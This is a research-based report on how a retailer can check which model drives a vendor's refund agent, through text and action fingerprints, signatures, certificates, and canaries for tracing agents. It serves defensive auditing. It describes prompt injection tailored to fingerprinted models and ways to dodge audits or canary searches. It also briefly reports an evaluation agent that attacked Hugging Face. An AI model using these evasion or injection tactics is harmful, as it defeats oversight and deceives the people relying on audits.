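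Cai and colleagues tried to detect quantised copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models by counting the positions where two answers had the same token. When 20% of answers came from the quantised copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy.

This kind of comparison is also sensitive to trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one provider left out the space at the start of every answer. An MMD test flagged the provider in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the researchers restored the space.

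### Ranking against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues propose a different test for models with public weights:

1. The tester sends the vendor 100 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. On its own machine, the tester generates 100 answers to each prompt with the genuine model.
3. The tester scores each answer by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, averaging the logarithms of their positions.
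4. For each prompt, the tester finds the rank of the vendor's score among the 100 local scores.

If the vendor serves the genuine model with the same settings, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. If they cluster near one end, the vendor is probably serving something else. The prompts can resemble normal traffic, which makes the test hard for the vendor to recognise.

Heavily compressed copies of a model were easier to detect than lightly compressed ones. Averaged over substitution shares from 0% to 100%, statistical power was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but only between 5% and 13% for 8-bit copies.

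### Repeatable wrong answers

If the contract names a closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra, the retailer can't run a copy, but it can buy access to the official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses that access to look for facts at the edge of the model's knowledge. Most models give the same answers about common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change from one attempt to the next. The useful questions are in between, where one model keeps giving the same answer while others answer differently. If the official model always dates a minor bridge to 1931 and other models don't, that answer helps identify it, even if the bridge opened in 1928.

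The tester has the official model propose numerical facts, asks about each under several settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The tester then asks again to measure how often the official model contradicts itself. GPT-5.4 did so on 1.6% of 317 questions, or about five. To allow for chance, the tester assumes that an honest service could have a mismatch rate of about 4%, or 13 questions. The test would flag a service at the 5% significance level only after about 20 mismatches.

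Among 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by cheaper or similarly priced models and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without substitution. It also worked with added role instructions, different temperatures and retrieved documents, raising no false alarms in 30 trials without substitution. An MMD-based test wrongly flagged 29 of the same 30 trials. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the initial search for questions. Partial substitution was harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, the test reached 95% power only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

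The test by Miao and colleagues is even cheaper. It repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. For four models, an audit using 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In trials with 16 possible models behind the service, audits of this size were correct more than 99.5% of the time. But for some models, even small changes to the instructions or settings could cause the test to reject the genuine model.

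Neither test suits the refund agent, because a sensible vendor would tell it to decline trivia and guessing games. The retailer could ask for a separate channel to the underlying model, but the vendor could serve the genuine model there and still use the cheaper one for refund claims.

### Honest vendors with different settings

Tests that check whether a provider's answers follow the same distribution as a known model's often raise false alarms, because providers can serve the same model in many ways. They choose its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words, and may penalise repetition or add their own instructions. Each choice changes the distribution of answers, so an honest provider can fail the test if the tester ran the same model with different settings.

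*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that tries to distinguish a change of settings from occasional substitution of another model. It reports that a change of settings makes the whole batch of answers somewhat more or less probable under the named model, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that remain very improbable.

The tester first calculates a surprise score for every answer. It runs the answer through a local copy of the named model, which gives a probability q for each token at temperature T. The surprise of the token at position t is s_t(T) = −log q, so unlikely tokens have high values. The score compares the answer's total surprise with what the model would produce on average:

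z(T) = Σ(s_t(T) − H_t(T)) / √(Σσ_t²(T)),

where H_t(T) is the average surprise at position t and σ_t²(T) is its variance. A typical answer scores near 0, and a score of 3 means that the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than average.

For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing an unusual word at each position in a 30-word answer. It would use three unusual words on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.64. An answer with eight unusual words scores (8 − 3)/1.64, or just over 3.

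The next step is temperature alignment, in which the tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.58 would increase the share of unusual words from 10% to 20%, which fits the vendor's answers if they contain six unusual words on average. The answer with eight unusual words then scores only 0.9, because eight is not unusually high for this batch.

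The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3, which is called the tail count. An honest vendor will have a few such answers too, so the tester needs a threshold. To set it, the tester generates answers with its local copy under 16 to 19 settings that an honest vendor might use, and simulates many honest audits for each setting. It then finds, for each setting, the tail count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts, and the test flags any vendor whose tail count exceeds it.

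Mei and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on 26 real endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) that appeared honest from their documentation and a short test. Seventeen served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B. To measure power, they mixed genuine answers with answers from a related model. The power figures below are for mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from the related model.

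| Named model and substitute | Replies | Largest false-alarm rate | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B | Up to 400 tokens, provider's settings | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | 0.003 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
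| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Up to 400 tokens, provider's settings | 0.069 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the threshold was seven, so at least eight of the 200 answers had to score above 3 to exceed it. About 20 of the answers came from the substitute, and the batch exceeded the threshold in a third of audits. When the rank-based test and an MMD test had to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither had any power in the two settings with short replies.

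API-TAIL's power also depends on who serves the substitute. In the second row, an outside provider served the older Qwen model. When the developer's own platform served it instead, power was zero at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and only 0.07 at 25%.

Repeating an audit can make up for modest power, but not for zero power. With a power of 0.33, as in the first row, six independent monthly audits would have about a 91% chance of catching the vendor at least once. But over the same six months, the honest endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate in that row would have a 19% chance of being flagged at least once.

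The vendor's hidden instructions are a bigger obstacle for the retailer. Mei and colleagues left providers that add their own instructions out of the 26. They tested one such provider of Qwen separately, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. A refund agent almost always has such instructions. Without knowing them, the retailer can't calculate how probable the reply "Refund refused, no damage visible" was, and it would risk accusing an honest vendor. The vendor can make better use of the test, because it knows its own instructions and can check the company it rents the model from.

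### This month's answers against last month's

The retailer doesn't need to know the instructions to detect a change. It can save the agent's answers to a set of test claims, submit similar claims later and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. This works with message-only access because the reference is the agent's earlier answers instead of the named model.

Some prompts are much more informative than others. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, describes a method that searches for "border inputs", where the model is close to a tie between possible outputs and a slight change to the model can change which one it gives. The method matched the accuracy of methods that also see token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

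For the retailer, the equivalent is a claim that could go either way, such as one for a coat with a loose seam. If the agent used to grant 50% of such claims and now grants 70%, the retailer would need about 90 test claims in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With clear-cut claims, the grant rate might not change.

Model services seem to change often without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, which suggested that undisclosed changes were "pervasive". The checks used token probabilities, which a customer who sees only text doesn't have. The researchers also had no complete record of real changes to compare with their alarms.

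An alarm about the refund agent could mean that the vendor has changed the model or rewritten the instructions. In either case, the retailer should repeat its tests of the agent's decisions. If the vendor has used the cheaper model since the first day, there is no change to detect.

### Flags among resellers

Measurements from 2026 suggest that model substitution is a real risk among relays, though they don't establish how common it is among vendors of finished agents.

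Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of them, and 11 (46%) failed a fingerprint check. Some requests for GPT-5 produced answers that looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. In a controlled trial, the fingerprint method wrongly flagged endpoints serving the correct model 3% of the time. But Fang and colleagues got false alarms from the same method in 19 of 30 trials that used the correct model with varied settings, so some of the 11 failures may also be false alarms. Large drops in accuracy are harder to dismiss. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

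Fang and colleagues used their own method to test 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven. Six of the seven were advertised as serving Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent measurement, covers 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It compared the accuracy of each relay's answers with that of the official service, and flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so price is at most a rough warning sign.

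A repeat of the test 11 to 18 days later flagged six relays for a second time. Of 35 relay-model pairs, five were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. One relay that charged the official price had matched the official Astra in the first round but fell almost 25 percentage points behind in the second. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct. These mixed answers are consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model, but they don't prove substitution.

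The flags could overstate or understate model substitution. One flagged relay reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than the official service, apparently because it wraps each request in instructions for a coding assistant. Such instructions could lower accuracy even if the model is unchanged. But when Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna in 25% of requests, their test flagged it only 4% of the time.

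### What a passed test rules out

A pass should reassure the retailer more when the test has more power. Suppose a quarter of all vendors use a substitute for 10% of their requests, and the retailer has solved the problem of hidden instructions. With a power of 0.33 and a false-alarm rate of 0.035, a pass lowers the probability that this vendor is substituting from 25% to 19%. With a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.002, it falls to 9%. With zero power, it stays at about 25%.

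This calculation assumes that the vendor can't recognise test requests and send only those to the genuine model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also notes that a weaker model can imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

After a pass, the platform may conclude that the test detected no difference between the answers to these prompts, in this period, and the named model's. It can largely rule out only the substitutes, at the shares of traffic, that the test would very probably have caught. A pass doesn't prove that the named model produced the answers, still less that it will produce next month's. For stronger evidence, the platform has to look beyond the text to the agent's tool calls or signed evidence from the hardware that runs the model. A failed test doesn't prove substitution, but it gives the retailer a good reason to ask the vendor what has changed.

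## Can an agent's actions show which model drives it?

A refund agent that declines trivia questions still has to handle refunds. For the torn coat, it might look up the order, check the return period and then call the refund tool. An agent driven by another model might call the refund tool at once and look up the order only after an error. If models differ reliably in such habits, they form a behavioural fingerprint that helps to tell one model from another. A platform that records tool calls could look for this fingerprint during ordinary work.

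### How the harness distorts a fingerprint

Fingerprinting methods designed for direct access to a model are less accurate when the model works inside an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few prepared questions, was more than 95% accurate across 42 model versions. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tested LLMmap on 24 models in three coding harnesses (*Who Is Behind the Harness?*, 2026), it named the right model only 45% to 57% of the time.

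The harness alters both the model's input and its output. It adds instructions, tool descriptions, earlier results and error messages to the tester's question, and any of these can change the model's answer. The observer sees that answer only after the harness has turned it into a tool call, reformatted it or dropped part of it.

Actions depend on the harness too. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared the mix of actions that agents used to repair software, scoring differences from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The mixes from the same model in two harnesses differed by 0.533, about as much as those from different generations of one model family (0.518). *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that two models made 131% and 84% more tool calls in a fuller harness than in a minimal one. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that harnesses also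 change more often than models. If the refund agent starts looking up every order twice, the vendor may have changed either the model or the harness.

A tester with enough examples can still identify a model from its text. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a classifier on conversations with six models under 40 sets of hidden instructions, and it identified the model with 98% accuracy. But they collected about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions, which a retailer couldn't do if it can't read the vendor's instructions.

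### Three pairs of coding tasks

Wang and colleagues instead use the agent's actions to fingerprint the model. Their method, LIDAR, is for a developer who runs a coding harness locally and rents the model from a remote service. The developer gives the agent three small tasks, each in an ordinary version (A) and a version that changes one condition (B). The last column of the table below gives possible equivalents for refunds, although Wang and colleagues tested only coding agents.

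| Pair | Coding task | Change in version B | Possible refund equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The prompt also requires a test run | Require the agent to confirm the payment in the ledger |
| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix a bug, confirm that the tests pass | The first test run returns a temporary error | Make the first order lookup fail with "try again" |
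| RESOLVE | Change how a program cleans up usernames, following a written specification | One existing test contradicts the specification | Put a note in the order that contradicts the return period |

Agents can take different steps to produce the same correct fix. On version A of VERIFY, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests without being told to.

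The audit has four steps:

1. For each genuine model, the developer runs all six task versions 15 times in the chosen harness. These 90 runs, called enrolment, provide the reference data.
2. LIDAR converts each set of six traces into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular version, such as whether the agent retried after the error without looking for its cause. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six traces.
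3. The developer runs the six versions through the service under audit, and LIDAR scores the result x against each reference model c.
4. A separate detector decides whether the best match is close enough to accept.

The score is

s_c(x) = log[(1/n_c) Σ exp(−d_ci(x)²/2t)],

where n_c is the number of reference sets for model c, and d_ci(x) is the distance between x and a point based on reference set i. The distance takes into account how much the 272 numbers normally vary and which ones vary together. The constant t controls how quickly a reference set loses influence as its distance grows.

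The verdict is "supports" if the detector accepts a match with the model the service named, "contradicts" if it accepts a match with another model, and "unknown" if it accepts no match.

When all 24 models were in the reference set, LIDAR identified the right one in 91.39% of audits in OpenCode, 96.30% in mini-swe-agent and 98.89% in OpenHands. In a trial with six models, Wang and colleagues tested simple disguises that altered the agent's final reply but not its actions. LIDAR's accuracy did not change, while the accuracy of a test based on maximum mean discrepancy fell from 83% to 17% in OpenCode.

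### Models outside the reference set

Those accuracy figures describe closed-set identification, where the right answer is always one of the candidates. The refund vendor could substitute a model that isn't on the retailer's list, such as one released last week or one it trained itself, and a closed-set classifier would still output the nearest candidate. The retailer therefore needs open-set identification, in which "none of these" is a possible answer.

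To test this, Wang and colleagues registered 16 of the models, used four others to develop the detector and kept the last four for the final test. Balanced accuracy averages the share of registered models that LIDAR correctly identified and accepted with the share of unregistered models that it rejected.

| Harness | Correct in closed set | Registered, correctly accepted | Unregistered, wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
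|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

Suppose LIDAR worked as well for refunds as it does in OpenCode, and 250 of 1,000 vendors secretly used an unregistered model. About 569 of the 750 honest vendors would get the verdict "supports", and 181 would not. At most 38 of the 250 dishonest vendors would get it. A retailer that saw "supports" could estimate the chance of substitution at 6% or less. But up to 46% of the vendors without that verdict would be honest, so failing to get it would be a poor basis for an accusation. A stricter setting cut wrong acceptances to 2.5% but also cut correct ones to 59%.

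The cheapest substitutes may be the hardest to detect. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. Oderinwale compared one such model with its teacher and found a distance of 0.250, about half the usual distance between models. A vendor could save money by substituting a distilled copy of the named model and still keep much of the original's behavior.

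LIDAR also assumes that one model handles the entire audit. If the vendor sent a random 10% of tasks to a substitute, the genuine model would have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of handling all six audit tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test such mixtures, unknown harnesses or deliberate imitation of another model's fingerprint.

### Formatting errors and their repair

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) look for smaller mistakes. They tell the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a field of a tool call. One such string is an order-like code, "ID-892", with an invisible character after the hyphen. Models split text into tokens differently, and some splits make the string hard to reproduce. The model may then write a malformed call, which a strict parser rejects. The harness returns the error message, and the model tries again.

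The first error helps distinguish model families. It can't distinguish Llama 3 8B from Llama 3 70B, because both split text the same way, but they repair the error differently. With "ID-892", both often add a stray line break after the invisible character, and the parser rejects the call. The smaller model then often cuts the string short and fails again, while the larger one more often writes the line break as a code that the parser accepts.

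AgentTrace therefore estimates how likely each model is to make each repair, given the first error and the repair before it. For a first result E and repairs r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability under model M is

P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × P(r₃ | r₂, E, M) × …

Suppose the larger model makes the correct repair 70% of the time and the smaller one 20%. One correct repair is then 3.5 times as likely under the larger model, and correct repairs in three separate probes are about 43 times as likely.

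AgentTrace identified the right model 65.2% of the time with one probe, 92.8% with 10 and 96.0% with 50, even though the substitute models were told to pose as GPT-4o. The order of repairs mattered. Counting the repairs without their order gave 77.0% accuracy. Using only the first result gave 66.8%, and did no better than chance at distinguishing two models of the same family.

The experiment covered six older models: GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models, two Qwen 2.5 models and a Mistral model. All were in the candidate set, so the 96.0% is a closed-set figure. Newer models may make fewer formatting errors and leave less to measure.

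Zhao and colleagues also kept the client-side harness fixed, including its tools, parser and retry rules. A harness that strips invisible characters or builds the tool call with ordinary code can remove the errors altogether. A harness that stops after the first failure leaves no repairs to compare.

### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

Some agents work through web pages instead of tools. If the refund agent used the retailer's staff website, the retailer could record its clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded such actions from 14 models as they answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. They summarised each session in 41 numbers, such as the average pause between clicks, and trained classifiers to identify the model from them.

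The best-known result, an F1 score of 96%, is for one easily recognised model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other sessions to that model. Macro F1, the average over all 14 models, was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing.

The classifiers also needed long sessions. Macro F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. A simple refund may take only a few clicks, so the retailer would have to combine events from many claims.

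These fingerprints did not carry over to another harness. With six models and two harnesses, classifiers scored 80% to 83% on the harness they were trained on and 10% to 21% on the other, where guessing would give about 17%. Training on both harnesses brought the scores to between 74% and 81%. Classifiers also transferred poorly between websites, scoring 26% to 30% with all 14 models. A retailer would need reference sessions from its own site with the vendor's harness.

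Lugoloobi and colleagues' detector also struggled to flag unknown models as new, including one that was easy to identify when it was in the training data. When they left that model, Seed-2.0-Lite, out of training, the detector did worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used typing, scrolling and mouse movements to distinguish seven browsing products, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Each product has its own harness, so the results show which product is visiting, not which model it uses. Signatures are used to identify who operates it.

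### When the vendor runs the harness

LIDAR and AgentTrace fit a form of action-visible access in which the vendor supplies only the model and the platform runs the harness. The refund vendor supplies a complete agent, so it is better placed than the retailer to use these methods.

If the vendor keeps the harness, the retailer no longer sees steps that stay on the vendor's machines, such as a malformed refund call that the harness corrects before sending. The retailer also can't run the same harness with models it knows to be genuine, so it has no reference data for the steps it does see.

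| Evidence | Message-only access | Action-visible access, vendor's harness | Platform-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of actions (LIDAR) | None | Calls to the platform's tools, without reference runs | Nearly all actions, with reference runs if the software accepts other models |
| Errors and repairs (AgentTrace) | None | Only errors that the harness passes on | Errors and repairs, if the platform can read the software's logs |
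| Clicks, typing and pauses | None | Activity on the platform's web pages | Activity on the platform's web pages |
| Choices between given options | Only if the agent answers such questions | Choices made through the platform's tools | Choices made through the platform's tools |

The last row is the most promising for an outsider because the platform decides which options to offer. *AgentProv* (2026) tests whether a provider serves the model it names by checking which tools the model selects. The retailer could similarly offer two order-lookup tools with different names and record which one the agent chooses.

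*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes a service that responds to an agent's data request by first returning a multiple-choice question that looks like a check for bots. Asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna chose blue and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose red, each 20 times out of 20. Ten such questions identified 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%. With 30 answers, the method was 99.7% accurate across seven models in four agents, and it didn't need a new set of reference answers for each agent. The weak transfer that Lugoloobi and colleagues found therefore doesn't apply to every method. Direct choices between options seem to depend less on the harness than the timing and order of clicks do.

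A service can learn about an agent's harness as well as its model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy systems for agents carrying out attacks and observed only what the agents did there. To obtain a password, an agent had to name its model and write a short record of the change it wanted to make. From the name and writing style together, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified which of four harnesses an agent used, with 92% accuracy, by delaying a response until the agent gave up or checking whether a password came back masked.

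A refund tool could require a written reason in the same way. But a dishonest vendor would make its agent give a false model name, leaving only the writing style as evidence. As with text tests, the vendor could also send suspicious questions to the genuine model.

### The cost of being identifiable

Strangers can use the same methods. Suppose the refund agent opens a parcel company's tracking page to check when the coat arrived. Whoever controls that page can record the agent's behaviour without its noticing and estimate which model it uses. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this:

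- Hide instructions in the page that are known to work on that model.
- Serve confusing or repetitive content that makes the model use more tokens, at the expense of whoever pays for it.
- Show false information only to agents with that model, so that an auditor whose agent uses a different one never sees it.

The vendor also loses a trade secret, since competitors who run a website can find out which model it rents.

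Retraining the classifier largely overcame simple defences. Random pauses between actions made it less accurate at first, but it mostly recovered after training on sessions with pauses. In a trial with four models, instructions to follow a standard browsing procedure cut macro F1 from 92% to 44%, but retraining raised it to 96%.

### The right model under other instructions

Even with a perfect identification, the retailer would learn only which model made the decisions. The vendor could still instruct that model to refuse every doubtful claim. A good model fingerprint is designed to stay the same under such instructions. AgentTrace stayed above 94% accuracy under three different sets of instructions, so a match does not show which set the vendor uses.

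The rest of the harness can affect results too, though studies disagree about how much. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only how a harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. These changes helped the model complete more tasks on two of three coding benchmarks when it had little room for context. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that switching between three established harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Neither study included a vendor with a financial reason to refuse refunds.

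White and colleagues' second method offers a way to notice new instructions from messages alone. It estimates whether two conversations came from the same model with the same instructions, and it works on instructions that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50 from each. The retailer could use it to compare this month's exchanges with last month's, but refund claims involve less conversation, so the method might need more of them.

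## What can signatures and attestation prove?

Fingerprints in an agent's text or actions provide only probabilistic evidence, and a determined vendor can blur them. Cryptography provides stronger evidence, but for a narrower set of claims. A digital signature can show which key approved a message, and a processor can sign a statement about the software it has loaded. For the refund agent, these methods help check the vendor's claims about who operates the agent and what it runs, and to some extent those about customer data.

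### From a signed card to a company

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign its Agent Card, the vendor's software puts the text m into a standard layout, so that a stray space can't change the result, and computes a signature s from m and the private key. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, m, s), which succeeds only if m is unchanged and s came from the matching private key. For example, the check fails if someone alters the card's address for refund claims.

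An impostor can still create its own keys and sign a card that carries the vendor's name. To guard against this, the vendor gets a certificate, which is a signed statement linking its domain to its public key. A certificate authority, a company that browsers and other software trust to issue certificates, signs the statement after checking that the vendor controls the domain. Many certificates confirm only control of the domain, not the legal name of a company. The retailer should therefore write the vendor's exact domain into the contract, or an impostor with a valid certificate for a similar domain could pass as the vendor.

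A2A makes the card's signature optional, and signing was adopted slowly. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that implementations mostly treated cards as descriptions, with no strong cryptographic links between their contents and anything a reader could verify.

Anyone can copy a signed card, so the platform also needs a live check. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites, provides one. Whenever the platform opens a TLS connection, the server must sign part of that exchange, which requires the private key for its certificate.

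TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent's call often passes through several systems, and that those after the first one to decrypt the traffic cannot see the original caller. The retailer, in turn, cannot see past the vendor's server. If that server forwards the torn coat claim to a subcontractor, the platform still sees a valid certificate for the vendor's domain. A signature on the final answer would not reveal the subcontractor either, since the vendor can sign an answer that somebody else produced.

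A certificate authority might also mistakenly give a stranger a certificate for the vendor's domain. Public logs make such errors visible. A log computes a hash of every certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any certificate changes the root. In a log of 1,048,576 certificates (2²⁰), it takes 20 hashes to prove that a particular one is included. The log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, so the vendor has to watch the log for certificates it never requested.

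The Agent Name Service (ANS) combines domains, certificates and logs for agents. In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority handles each agent's application, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the agent's key to its verified name and organisation. The certificate expires unless the agent renews its registration, and the authority can revoke it earlier, for example if someone steals the key.

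Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com as an example of a name in the current version. A company that contacts this agent can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the other side holds the key. None of these checks reveals the model behind the name. The project leaves each application to decide what an identified agent may do, so the retailer would still have to enforce the $200 limit itself. The published specifications are drafts.

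### Standards work in late 2026

Much of the remaining work is taking place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

The IETF has many draft proposals about agents and delegation. In June 2026, a participant in its group for OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to a service, asked Claude to find them all. According to IETF (2026) minutes, the search found 32 from the previous six months, including seven on the mechanics of delegation.

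Six engineers at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies think that agents need few new protocols. Their paper, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), proposes combining OAuth with WIMSE, a framework that gives running software its own identity. According to minutes of a June discussion (IETF, 2026), an agent needs a credential as well as an identifier, because anyone can copy an identifier into a message, while a credential proves cryptographically that the sender owns it. As of July, the WIMSE group hoped to finish its credential format before the November meeting (IETF notes).

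There was less agreement on how agents from different companies should communicate. In July, participants voted 154 to 51 to set up a working group on agent protocols but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, Forkast reported. The group would not control the protocols that the refund vendor is likely to use. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record that the group could refer to A2A and MCP and coordinate with their developers, but not direct them.

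The November meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. The session's IETF agenda excluded presentations of solutions and gave the most time to what a future working group should cover. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a more basic problem that came up at the same meeting. Engineers have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. If the vendor runs 50 copies of its refund agent and an attacker takes over one, the retailer can't tell from the software's name which copy to block. Flanagan also warns that services could use ag ­­­ents' identifiers to track the people who use those agents.

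NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can use existing standards to identify agents and control their access. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still being planned when *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announced a November talk about it. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the project as a demonstration for agents in enterprise settings, so it may not help a retailer much in identifying another company's agent.

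NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that an API key, a fixed password for software, doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. It recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also requires the caller to show that it holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the access token can't use it. If the retailer issues credentials with this protection, a stranger who finds a token in the vendor's leaked logs can't use it to call the refund tool.

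### Tracing an agent to an account

Certificates work for agents whose operators want to be recognised. Suppose an unknown agent floods the retailer with invented complaints about coats. The retailer sees the messages, and the company that hosts the agent's model has a record of who pays for it, but neither company can connect the messages to the payer on its own. Evidence was split in the same way in the 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face was investigating an attack by an autonomous agent while OpenAI was separately investigating anomalies in one of its own evaluations. It became clear only when the two investigations connected that OpenAI's evaluation had produced the attack.

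Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a protocol for making this connection. It relies on canaries, which are distinctive signals placed in text that the agent will read. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, runs the search on behalf of the victim:

1. The authority puts a canary in a message to the agent, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19.
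2. It records when the agent read the message and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating model company.
3. Each company searches the model inputs that it logged in that window.
4. The company identifies the matching session and account. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or return the result to the authority for a legal process.

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
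|---|---|---|
| Retailer, as the victim | The agent's messages and actions | The model company, session and account |
| Authority | Its exchange with the agent, the canary and any matches returned | Model calls and unrelated sessions |
| Model company | Model inputs and outputs, the account, and the search request | The agent's tools and its actions elsewhere |
| Agent's operator | Everything in its own software, including text that contains the canary | The search request and the company's logs |

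Codes work well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code planted in a conversation. But a program that summarises or rewords each message before it reaches the model can remove the code. Against operators who do this, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the message, such as the caller's mood or a habit of speech. Each property is common on its own, so the authority secretly draws a combination of them. Choosing 5 of 30 properties gives 142,506 possible combinations. The model company uses a classifier to detect the properties and reports any session that contains enough of them.

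With five properties and a threshold of three, this search found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, it would return about 150 innocent sessions along with the right one. A stricter version, with nine properties and a threshold of six, would return about 20 innocent sessions but find the right one only 79% of the time. A match is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove guilt. The conversations were synthetic, so error rates in real traffic could differ.

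The operator can try to evade detection by rewriting or ignoring messages. With five properties, simple rephrasing reduced detection to 83.1%. An operator who knew all 30 possible properties and rewrote each one it found cut detection to 19.2%. Using nine properties raised detection under this attack to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed about 28% of the names and other entities in the messages and 27% of the numbers. An operator could instead ignore every message that contained suspiciously many of the 30 properties, but to defeat the stricter search this way, it would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

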